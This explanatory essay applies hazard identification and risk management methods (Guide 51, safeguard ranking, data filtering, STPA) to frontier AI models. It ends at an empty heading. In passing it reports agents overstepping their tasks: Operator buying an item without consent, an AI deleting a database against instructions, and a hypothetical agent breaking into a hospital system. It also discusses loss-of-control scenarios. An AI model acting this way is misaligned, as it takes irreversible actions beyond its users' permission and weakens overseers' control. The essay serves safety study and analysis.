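# Identifying hazards and understanding risk before governing advanced AI

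## What is a hazard, and what does it mean to identify one?

Hazard identification is the search for ways a product or system could cause harm. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and medical devices do it early and repeatedly. They then estimate how much risk each hazard poses, judge whether that risk is acceptable, and choose safeguards for the hazards that need them.

In recent years, researchers, governments and AI developers have tried to apply the same discipline to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A company trains such a model once, and very large numbers of people then use it for their own purposes, from drafting letters to running programs on a computer. It is not yet clear how well a method made for machines with a known job transfers to these models, and much of the argument depends on what people mean by "identifying" a hazard.

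### From hazard to harm

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards, wrote it for people who draft safety standards for almost any kind of product. It predates today's AI models, but ISO/IEC confirmed it as current in July 2025.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A user connects it to the internet and gives it stolen passwords, including one that belongs to a hospital employee.

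| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model's ability to exploit software flaws |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The model has internet access and a working password for the hospital |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The model enters the hospital's network and locks the patient records |
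| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | Doctors postpone treatment, and some patients get worse |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely such a delay is, and how badly patients would suffer from it |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after measures to reduce it | The chance and severity of the same harm once the hospital has fixed its software and the developer has trained the model to refuse hacking requests |
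| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that people accept in a given context, given society's current values | The rate of such failures that patients and regulators would put up with |

The capability in this example exists. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cybersecurity tasks.

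A hazard does no harm by itself, and it may be useful. The skill that lets a model break into a hospital's network also lets the hospital's engineers find and repair its weak points. ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. If the model never gets network access, there is no exposure and this particular risk is absent, although the hazard has not changed. If the hospital keeps paper copies of its records, the break-in may still happen without hurting anyone.

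Tolerable risk is the least technical of these terms, since it depends on what a society will accept. Some industries define it numerically. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) cite the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, which is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. They found no AI developer that had set itself an explicit limit of this kind. AI policy also uses "harm" more broadly than Guide 51 does, to include damage to society such as the manipulation of voters.

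ISO/IEC describe safety as protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. Safeguards against recognised hazards, however good, may not protect against one that nobody has recognised.

The usual definition of risk identification comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2022), a general vocabulary for organisations of every sort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". It covers the sources of risk, the events that might occur, their causes and their potential consequences. By this definition, an entry reading "cyberattack" only begins to identify a risk, because it leaves out the source, the causes and the consequences.

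### Why a model's hazards are hard to list

Under Guide 51, a manufacturer starts with a product's likely users and intended use, adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then lists the hazards at each stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal. For a bench saw, the list may be long but it is finite, because the manufacturer chose the blade and the motor and knows how people use saws.

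A frontier model has no single intended use. The same model can take notes in a hospital, run a legal search tool and help a pupil with homework, and other companies retrain it or build it into products that its developer never sees. Ziosi and colleagues call the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and observe that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The idea of foreseeable misuse is still useful here, since it is easy to predict that criminals will want a model that is good at hacking. The greater difficulty is the number of uses, along with harms that arise only when someone combines a model with tools and software in a way nobody had before.

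Developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, rather than choosing its abilities as an engineer chooses a blade. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model does well on a broad range of tasks. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. Its hacking skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Tendencies can arise in a similar way. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe tendencies that emerge unpredictably as models grow, without being explicitly taught.

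Mythos Preview's offensive cyber capabilities were only partly a surprise. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act, listed such capabilities as a possible source of risk nine months before Anthropic announced the model. People had already named this kind of hazard, but testers still had to discover how strong it was in this model.

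### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

On most machines, an inspector can point to the hazard, such as a blade, a hot surface or a high voltage. With an AI model, the source of risk may be a capability, a propensity or an affordance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, what a model can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Affordances lie outside the model. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, a collection of summaries from an AI safety organisation, defines them as "the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that a system has available. Internet access and passwords are examples.

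The European Commission's code lists fourteen capabilities, including long-range planning and the ability to evade human oversight. It also lists ten propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts or to resist changes to the model's goals. A third list covers thirteen affordances and other features of the setting, including access to tools, the number of users and the level of human oversight. All three lists are open-ended.

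The hospital could be harmed in two ways. In the first, a criminal tells the model to break in and it complies, so capability and access matter most. In the second, an employee asks an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools) to fetch a missing file, and the agent breaks into a restricted system because that is the quickest way to get it. The model's capability may be the same in both cases, but in the second the harm depends on its propensity to go beyond the task. The AI Security Institute's finding about Mythos Preview concerns the first case, because its testers ordered the attacks and supplied the network access. The finding doesn't show whether the model would attack a network unasked.

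A propensity can also cause trouble when the capability is ordinary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo Research, describes a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. The agent bought it without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent before taking steps the user could not undo. Buying something online takes little skill, and the problem came from a tendency to overstep, together with the means to pay.

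Guide 51 has no separate terms for these sources, but they roughly fit its scheme. A dangerous capability is the hazard, an affordance helps create the hazardous situation, and a propensity raises or lowers the chance of the hazardous event. Some propensities, however, are hazards in their own right. For example, a model's tendency to confidently state false medical claims can lead to injury even if the model has no dangerous capability.

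Researchers have measured capabilities for much longer than propensities, and the two need different mathematics. In the usual model of capability, which comes from educational testing, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the task's difficulty, so more ability never hurts. But a propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the educational model to cover this, with the ordinary capability curve as a special case. In its example, a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skill alone would suggest. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* applies the idea by giving each test item a lower and an upper limit. Testers use written instructions to move the AI model along a scale from −3 to +3, score its answers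 against those limits, and use the scores to estimate its position on the scale.

Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' published safety rules concentrate on capabilities and some propensities, and are less systematic about affordances and the setting in which a model is used. This gap matters because a developer can change a model's affordances in an afternoon, for instance by connecting it to a payment system, without changing the model itself.

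### Noticing, naming and understanding

People say that they have "identified" a hazard when they have noticed a signal, named the hazard, or understood how it could cause harm. A signal is something unexpected that may or may not matter. For example, a tester might read the log of a routine coding task and see that the model scanned a neighbouring computer for ways in, which the task did not require. Naming the hazard means stating the potential source of harm, such as the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in networked machines. Understanding it requires much more, because one must be able to explain how that ability would lead to a harm such as delayed hospital treatment: who would be running the model, with what access, against which hospital systems, how often the attempt would succeed, and where someone could interrupt it. Such an explanation is a risk model, whether or not it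 includes probabilities.

These achievements need not come in that order, and one can exist for years without the others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* also mentions an AI system that deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code. This is a very clear signal, but the event alone does not settle whether it points to an unreliable tool that needs a confirmation button or to an early and harmless form of something much worse.

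Loss of control is the reverse case, a hazard that has a name but little agreement about what it involves. The European Commission's code requires the developers who sign it to consider this risk for every model the code covers, and defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". When Apollo Research reviewed the literature for *The Loss of Control Playbook*, it assessed 40 scenarios and found only 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. Estimated damage in those 12 ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Read literally, the code's definition would also cover the deleted database, but the *Playbook* rejects that reading because it would make the category too broad to be useful. A developer can therefore correctly list "loss of control" as a risk and still know very little about how it would happen.

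New information can also show that people understand a hazard less well than they thought. Campos and colleagues give the example of AI models that accept very long inputs. A risk model for biological weapons might assume that an AI model can help an attacker only with knowledge it absorbed in training. If the AI model can instead learn from documents the attacker supplies, the same hazard can lead to harm in a different way, and the developer has to reassess the risk.

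### The stages of risk management

Identification is the second of five stages in the risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, following ISO's general standard. In planning, an organisation sets the scope of the work and the criteria for acceptable risk. In identification, it looks for sources of risk, possible events, existing controls and consequences. In analysis, it gathers the information needed to estimate likelihood and severity. In evaluation, it compares the estimate with the criteria, and in mitigation it reduces the risk until the risk meets the criteria. Safeguards come last because an organisation should first know what they are for. Risk evaluation means judging whether a risk is acceptable, and it differs from capability evaluation, which means testing what a model can do.

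Other documents divide these steps differently. ISO/IEC count finding hazards as part of risk analysis. The documents differ most on where they place testing, especially red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. Campos and colleagues place red-teaming under identification when it is open-ended, meaning the testers have no fixed list of risks to look for. The European Commission's code puts both red-teaming and capability evaluation under analysis, but calls for some open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats tests for specific dangerous capabilities as identification, but lists red-teaming and other model evaluations under analysis and evaluation.

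The labels matter when a developer reports that it has finished identifying risks. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, that statement implies that testers have already probed the model for hazards nobody had listed. Under the code, the developer might have a list of risks and a set of written scenarios but still have most of the testing to do.

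## Why should identification come before mitigation?

A developer cannot guard against everything, and a safeguard that suits one hazard may do nothing about another. The argument for identifying hazards first has four premises:

1. A safeguard works by interrupting a particular path from a hazard to a harm.
2. Money, time and skilled people are limited, so a developer has to choose between safeguards.
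3. A developer can judge residual risk only for the hazards it has recognised.
4. The most reliable safeguards are changes to the design, and these cost least early on.

If all four premises hold, a developer that chooses safeguards before looking for hazards will probably spend its money badly and won't know what risk remains. But each premise has exceptions, which affect how strictly anyone should apply the rule.

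### What a safeguard acts on

In the hospital example, the developer could train the model to refuse requests for hacking. This addresses the case where a criminal tells the model to break in, but it does little about the agent that breaks in while fetching a file for an employee, because nobody requested any hacking. The developer could instead make the agent ask its user for permission before it enters a new system, which the employee would probably refuse but the criminal would grant.

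ISO/IEC advise people who write standards to name the objective instead of using the word "safe" wherever possible, so that a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. A standard that sets performance requirements for protective measures should also list the risks to control and explain how to check each measure. If a developer calls its model "safe" without naming any hazards, outsiders have very little to check.

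Safeguards can also create new risks. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. Ziosi and colleagues note that optimising for human approval can make a model sycophantic, so that it panders to users at the expense of the truth. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which applies safety engineering methods to frontier AI, gives sycophancy as an example of a risk that a developer might knowingly accept in return for fewer harmful answers. ISO/IEC warn against reducing one risk in a way that produces another intolerable one. A developer can follow that advice only if it has examined both risks.

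### Two hazards and one budget

Suppose a model poses two hazards and the developer can afford only one safeguard. Each year, hazard A has a 2% chance of causing harm with a severity of 10 (say, $10 million in damage), and hazard B has a 1% chance of causing harm with a severity of 100. Multiplying probability by severity gives expected yearly losses of 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, or 1.2 in total. These numbers are invented, and each single measure in the table costs the same.

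| Measure | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
| Stop 90% of the loss from A | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 15% |
| Stop 90% of the loss from B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Halve the loss from both | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Halve both, then stop 90% of what remains of B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | about 88% |

A developer that has recognised only hazard A will buy the safeguard against A, which cuts the total risk by 15%. It will then report a residual risk of 0.02, although the true figure is 1.02, about fifty times as high. Even if the developer has done everything else correctly, its figure is wrong because it leaves out B. Spending the same money on B would have cut the total by 75%.

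ISO/IEC defines "safe" as protected from recognised hazards, so the developer's report is accurate about A even though it doesn't cover B. A reader could easily assume that it covers the whole model.

The mistake may take a long time to show. If B has a 1% chance of causing harm each year, there is about a 90% chance that it will cause none in its first ten years. ISO/IEC caution that a lack of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. Ziosi and colleagues see a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

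But the example also supports an objection to the argument. A general measure that halves both losses cuts the total by 50%, and the developer can install it without knowing about B. Campos and colleagues describe several such measures, including extreme isolation of the computers that store a model's parameters and strict lists of the software allowed to run on them. An emergency stop on a machine is a simpler case, since it works for many kinds of failure if somebody notices in time. At the hospital, keeping the agent off the network would prevent both break-ins and others that nobody has imagined.

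Whether a general measure beats a targeted one depends on how much of the total risk the targeted hazard accounts for. Suppose a general measure removes a fraction *g* of all expected loss, and a targeted measure removes a fraction *t* of the loss from one hazard, whose share of the total is *s*. The general measure is better whenever *g* > *t* × *s*. Hazard A accounts for one sixth of the total, so a general measure has to remove more than 15% of all expected loss to beat the safeguard against A. To beat the safeguard against B, it has to remove more than 75%.

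If the developer knows that both hazards exist but not which is worse, targeting one at random will cut the total by 45% on average, which is less than the general measure achieves. General safeguards make more sense the less a developer knows. Learning that B is the larger hazard would let the developer reduce the remaining loss from 0.6 to 0.3 a year, so in this example that knowledge is worth up to 0.3 a year.

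General safeguards still rest on assumptions about how harm occurs. For example, cutting off the model's network access does not stop a doctor from believing a false medical claim on the screen. It also makes the model less useful, since the hospital's engineers can no longer use it to look for weak points in their live systems. A developer that understands the hazards can lift restrictions that achieve little and add targeted safeguards where they are needed. General and targeted safeguards can work well together, as the last row of the table shows, at least if neither interferes with the other.

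Expected loss is also a crude guide when the possible harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite and outweigh everything else in the calculation. British safety regulation deals with this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They still have to identify the risk before they can reduce it.

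### Design, guards and instructions

ISO/IEC rank safeguards in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users. For a bench saw, these might be a less powerful motor, a cover over the blade and a warning in the manual. A safe design is likely to stay effective because it is part of the product, whereas even a good guard can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC do not allow information to replace the other two.

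Ziosi and colleagues try to apply this ranking to AI. Their order starts with the model's training data, followed by further training that shapes its behaviour, then filters and monitors around the model, and finally information that helps other organisations protect themselves. Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closest to inherently safe design, but a developer can do this only before or during training and has to know what to remove.

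O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and they used less dangerous biology as a stand-in. They first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This excluded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small AI classifier, which kept some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

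The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data, then attacked them by training them further on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, over ten times more than models with the best existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A developer that recognised the hazard only after training would have to repeat the whole training run to get the same protection.

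O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think suitable text may be harder to get. The dataset behind their key terms came from a team that reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

But filtering doesn't suit every hazard. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as producing toxic text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this view. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, rewriting harmful passages in the training data to explain the dangers, turning the worst ones into examples of refusal, and, for some models, tagging harmful text with a special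 marker. Some models got this material from the start, others after 20% or 60% of training, and another group saw only safe text throughout.

In ordinary text generation, the models that got the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest straight after training, and those that had seen only safe text were the least safe. A developer that mistakes a harmful tendency for dangerous knowledge might therefore remove material a model needs to learn what to refuse. Both teams used models far smaller than frontier models, where the effects may differ in size or even direction.

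The experiment by Sam and colleagues also complicates the idea that earlier is better. Under ordinary generation, it was often best to delay the safety material. But the researchers also tested a method that discards possible continuations when the model predicts that the harmful-content marker will come next, and in most of those tests, including the material from the beginning worked best. The best starting point therefore depended on how people would later use the model. A developer that wants to introduce a measure 20% of the way through training still has to plan for it beforehand. The premise about cost therefore supports deciding on a measure early more than it supports starting the measure early, since the measure may work better if it comes a little later.

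### Before the final training run

Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run begins. Developers would collect known risks from the literature and work out how each could lead to harm. They would also decide how much risk to accept and which test results would require stronger safeguards. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance, would help them predict which of those results the new model is likely to reach. They could then start building the safeguards in advance.

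Risk identification should start early because some protections, such as strong security against theft of the model, take a long time to build. Once a release date is near, commercial pressure may also push a company to compromise on safety. Campos and colleagues add that early preparation avoids later delays, since only the measurements and open-ended red-teaming have to wait for the model.

AI may also need earlier attention than some other technologies. An aircraft's main risks begin when it flies, but Campos and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of an AI model while it is still in training. A safety review just before release would come too late to prevent that loss of control.

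Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. Many mainly cover whether a finished model is safe to deploy and include little about the choices that went into making it. In aerospace, they argue, confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. If a developer begins its safety work with the final tests, it may not discover a serious hazard until guards and instructions are the only affordable options left.

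Early planning is weakest when it relies on predicting capabilities. A planner could have listed cyberattacks as a risk and still misjudged how good Claude Mythos Preview would be at them. Campos and colleagues accept that scaling laws are not enough to predict capabilities, so they want developers to keep measuring them during training, look for unexpected ones through red-teaming, and revise their risk models when they find something significant.

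Developers may also find during planning that no adequate safeguard exists. Campos and colleagues write that developers have few ways to limit the most serious risks, so in practice the main thing they can vary is how capable the model is, and that a developer must pause development if it cannot reach the level of protection it needs. Identifying the hazard then helps the developer decide whether to continue, which may matter more than choosing between safeguards.

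### How much understanding is enough?

The claim that identification should come before mitigation can mean at least three things:

- **The strict version:** nobody should apply any safeguard until they fully understand the hazard.
- **The tailoring version:** nobody should design a safeguard for a specific hazard until they understand that hazard, but general safeguards can go ahead.
- **The loop version:** developers start by looking for hazards, apply safeguards to those they find, and use what they learn to look again.

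It is hard to defend a strict rule that identification must be finished before mitigation begins. ISO/IEC note that designers usually apply safe design measures intuitively in the preliminary design, and that some hazards therefore need no further work at the first assessment. Understanding is also never complete, so a company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard could always call for another study.

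The two-hazard example illustrates how much harm such a delay might cause. Suppose the model is already in use and it takes a year of study to discover B. A developer that waits without any safeguard has an expected loss of 1.2 in the first year and 0.3 in each later year, once it has installed the safeguard against B. A developer that installs the general measure immediately and never investigates has an expected loss of 0.6 every year. The developer that waited needs three years to bring its total expected loss level with the other's. It would have done better to install the general measure at once and study the hazards in the meantime, for an expected loss of 0.6 in the first year and 0.3 or less in each later year. If the model is not yet in use, waiting exposes nobody to harm from it, but people go without its benefits.

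The tailoring version is much more reasonable, and it is nearly true by definition, since nobody can fit a safeguard to a hazard they know nothing about. It is harder to say how much they need to know. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around an existing public test of biological knowledge, and chose not to address where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They designed a promising safeguard by identifying the dangerous knowledge, without a detailed account of who might build a weapon or how. That would not be enough to estimate how much the filter lowers the chance of an attack.

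The standards support repeating identification after mitigation, as well as doing it first. ISO/IEC call the "iterative process of risk assessment and risk reduction" essential for every hazard. In their procedure, a manufacturer that finds a risk intolerable reduces it and then assesses it again. They also want standards to include ways to check that the chosen measures work. Ziosi and colleagues likewise find that risk management standards call for a new assessment after mitigation. Feakins and colleagues describe safety management as work that begins with the system and its hazards and continues until the system goes out of service.

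One good reason to put safeguards inside the loop is that people learn from using them. Ziosi and colleagues report very limited evidence on how well safeguards for frontier AI work, partly because many are new and some have no sustained record in real-world conditions, which more analysis beforehand cannot supply. Campos and colleagues expect developers to learn from records of use after release, which might show that the original risk model was too optimistic.

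O'Brien and colleagues went through a small version of this loop in their experiments. After filtering dangerous information out of the training data, they found that the models could still use such information if someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this problem. But an attack that combined supplied documents with further training got past every defence they tested.

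## How can hazards be found by analysis, before testing?

Before the final training run there is no finished model to test, so people have to look for hazards by analyzing the design. Safety engineers have long done this for factories and aircraft. They ask the same questions about every part of a design, to rely less on what a few experts happen to think of in a meeting.

In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024), Falzone and Sloss of Google divide any such technique into three parts: a way to model the system, a theory of how things go wrong, and a procedure for searching the model. The table compares six techniques by how they search and what they assume. Its questions are about the hospital agent from earlier, which an employee has asked to fetch a missing file.

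| Technique | How the team searches | A question it might raise | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | Applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of the design | What if the agent makes more attempts to open the file than we intended? | The designers have stated what they intend |
| SWIFT (structured what-if technique) | Uses broader prompts, such as timing or amount, to ask "what if" questions | What if the request arrives at night, when nobody is watching? | The team can imagine how people will use the system |
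| FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) | Splits the system into parts and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect | What if the program that logs the agent's actions crashes? | People can understand the parts separately |
| Fishbone diagram | Starts from a harmful event and works back to possible causes | Why might doctors lose access to patient records? | The team knows which event to worry about |
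| Risk taxonomy | Goes through a list of risks that other people have recorded | Could the agent leak private data? | New hazards resemble recorded ones |
| Aspect-oriented hazard analysis | Goes through the system's features and the areas of life it could affect | What could the agent do if it had every password in the hospital? | The team can judge how strong each feature might become |

### Guidewords, parts and causes

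HAZOP works well when designers have decided what each part of a system should do. In a chemical plant, the team might combine "more" with "pressure", then ask what could raise the pressure in a pipe above its intended level and what would happen next. A developer can do the same for behaviour it has specified for an agent, such as how many steps the agent may take before asking for permission. But nobody has specified most of what a general-purpose model does, so there is often no intended behaviour to compare with. SWIFT needs less detail about the design and is easier to apply to AI, but it relies more on the team's imagination, which cannot cover every use of such a model.

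FMEA is hard to apply to an AI model itself. A power grid consists of generators, lines, transformers and breakers, so engineers can study how each one fails and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a modern AI model does not divide up in this way. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that even its developers lack a complete description of its internal logic. FMEA can still cover the ordinary software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests.

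Even a perfect list of failures would leave out accidents in which nothing fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down its engines as soon as it landed. The sensors on its legs were so sensitive that they gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The hospital agent that breaks into a restricted system has not failed in FMEA's sense either, because it carried out its task, though in a way nobody wanted.

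In a fishbone diagram, the team draws the harmful event as the head of a fish and the possible causes as its bones. This requires no blueprint of the system. Koessler and Schuett, in a 2023 review that Ziosi and colleagues cite, consider the method useful for AI because it works even when people are very uncertain about the system. They also warn that it suits some risks badly, such as those from competition between companies, where each company's haste makes the others hurry too. The diagram runs from causes to one effect, so it cannot show such a loop well. It also cannot reveal a kind of harm that the team had not thought of, because the team starts from the harm.

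### Lists and features

A taxonomy lets people start from risks that others have already identified. The best-known example for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks that people have observed or predicted. Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give everyone involved the same picture of the risks. But almost every entry in a general list of AI risks applies to some use of a general-purpose model, so the developer still has to work out which ones matter for a particular system.

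Wisakanto and colleagues try to build a list around the system under study. Their aspect-oriented hazard analysis sorts the features of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, such as internet access;
- impact domains, the parts of individual life, society or the natural world where harm would occur.

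Each category branches into groups, then aspects, then clusters, and finally individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, but the individual hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add the ones relevant to their own system. They can borrow ideas from other fields, such as a catalogue of hacking techniques that includes phishing, or tricking people with fake messages. From that entry, an assessor might add, under knowledge of psychology, the hazard of a model writing a different, convincing message for every hospital employee.

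Assessors then examine the aspects in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system and hold everything else fixed. If the hospital agent had every password, for example, it could lock the records without any skill at hacking, so limits on its hacking ability would no longer protect anyone. In competence-incompetence analysis, assessors consider what harm the system could cause by succeeding at something people do not want, such as breaking in, or by failing at something they do want, such as fetching the right patient's file. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence, which standard tests for errors are less likely to catch. They are also concerned about mixtures, such as an agent that is good at planning but bad at noticing side effects.

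In the last method, aspect interaction analysis, assessors look for harms that need a combination of aspects. A list of 50 aspects contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through the pairs, but for larger groups suggest using known and imagined threats instead of trying every combination.

They acknowledge that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they choose breadth over depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems sensible for a general-purpose model. But before training, a team can only forecast the highest level a capability could plausibly reach. A team that underestimates a model's hacking skill, as planners could easily have done with Claude Mythos Preview, will misjudge the risk even if it considers the right hazard.

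### Hazards as failures of control

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures to control a system well enough to keep it out of dangerous conditions. Control can fail because of a broken part, a bad instruction, a missing report, or two working parts that interact badly. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the underlying theory in the early 2000s. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that the method is widely used in aviation, rail, car-making and defence, and argues that AI companies should try it.

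The method has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data.
2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of the controllers (people, teams or programs), the control actions they can take, and the feedback they receive.
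3. Go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action, or why a safe one might have no effect.

STPA uses "hazard" differently from Guide 51. Leveson and Thomas define it as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A model's skill at hacking is a hazard in Guide 51 but not in STPA, because nobody is trying to prevent the skill itself. An STPA hazard would be a state such as "criminals have access to a model that can break into hospital networks and does not refuse". This is closer to a "hazardous situation" in Guide 51, and "hazardous state" is a less confusing name for it.

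Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten of these states. The descriptions should not mention a particular component, because that would narrow the search too early, or use the word "unsafe", because it leaves the danger unspecified. The team then rewrites each state as a constraint that rules it out, for example that criminals must not have access to such a model.

Every controller also needs a process model, which is STPA's term for the controller's representation of the state of what it controls. Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when this model is wrong. For example, the Mars lander's software incorrectly indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground.

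### A committee that approves models

Suppose an AI company has a safety committee that must approve each model before release. Testers report their results to the committee, and engineers release the model if the committee approves it. The company wants to prevent harm to hospital patients, and the hazardous state is the one described above. "Approve the model for release" is a control action, and in STPA there are four ways it could be unsafe.

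| How the action is unsafe | In the release pipeline |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when safety requires it | The committee withholds approval from a corrected model, so the old one, which criminals can easily trick into hacking, stays in use |
| The controller takes it when it is dangerous | The committee approves a model that can break into hospital networks and has no working safeguards |
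| The controller takes it at the wrong time | The committee approves the model before testers have tried it with the tools that customers will connect to it |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The approval still stands after engineers have retrained the model and weakened its tendency to refuse |

People discussing this informally would probably cover the second row, since approving a dangerous model is the obvious mistake. They might easily miss the first, because people tend to think withholding approval is safe. It often is for an entirely new product, but here it leaves a worse model in use.

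The table does not explain why any of this would happen. For that, the team goes on to loss scenarios. The USENIX article gives four standard places to look, which for an approval that has outlived the model would be:

- The committee makes a bad decision. Its rules require approval only for new models, so it treats the retrained one as already approved.
- The committee gets wrong or missing feedback. Nobody tells it that the engineers have retrained the model.
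- The committee's instruction does not arrive. It withdraws approval, but the message goes to a manager who has left the company.
- The people who receive the instruction do not carry it out. The engineers keep the model running because a large customer depends on it.

Each scenario calls for a different safeguard. The company could change the rule, automatically notify the committee of every change, make approvals expire, or give the committee the power to switch off the model directly. More testing of the original model would not help in any of these scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for writing such scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

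Something similar happened at Google in 2021. A program there automatically reduces the computing resources reserved for any service that seems to need less. It received incorrect data about a critical service and calculated a limit far below what the service was using. Google's system delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it sent no notice that the change was coming. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage. According to the USENIX article, engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program made decisions and less to the data it received.

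STPA avoids the main difficulty with FMEA because the team can treat the AI model as a single box in the diagram without knowing how it works inside. But the team must start with a list of losses and hazardous states, which Mylius suggests getting from threat modelling, the study of how an adversary might cause harm. STPA therefore would not have revealed that Mythos Preview was good at hacking, though it could have shown how a model with that skill might get past a committee.

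The method also assumes that somebody is in control. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over. The committee can withdraw its approval of a model that runs only on the company's own computers. But if the company has published the model's parameters, people will have copies that no control action can affect, and most of the diagram applies only to the decision to publish.

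### Does structured analysis find more?

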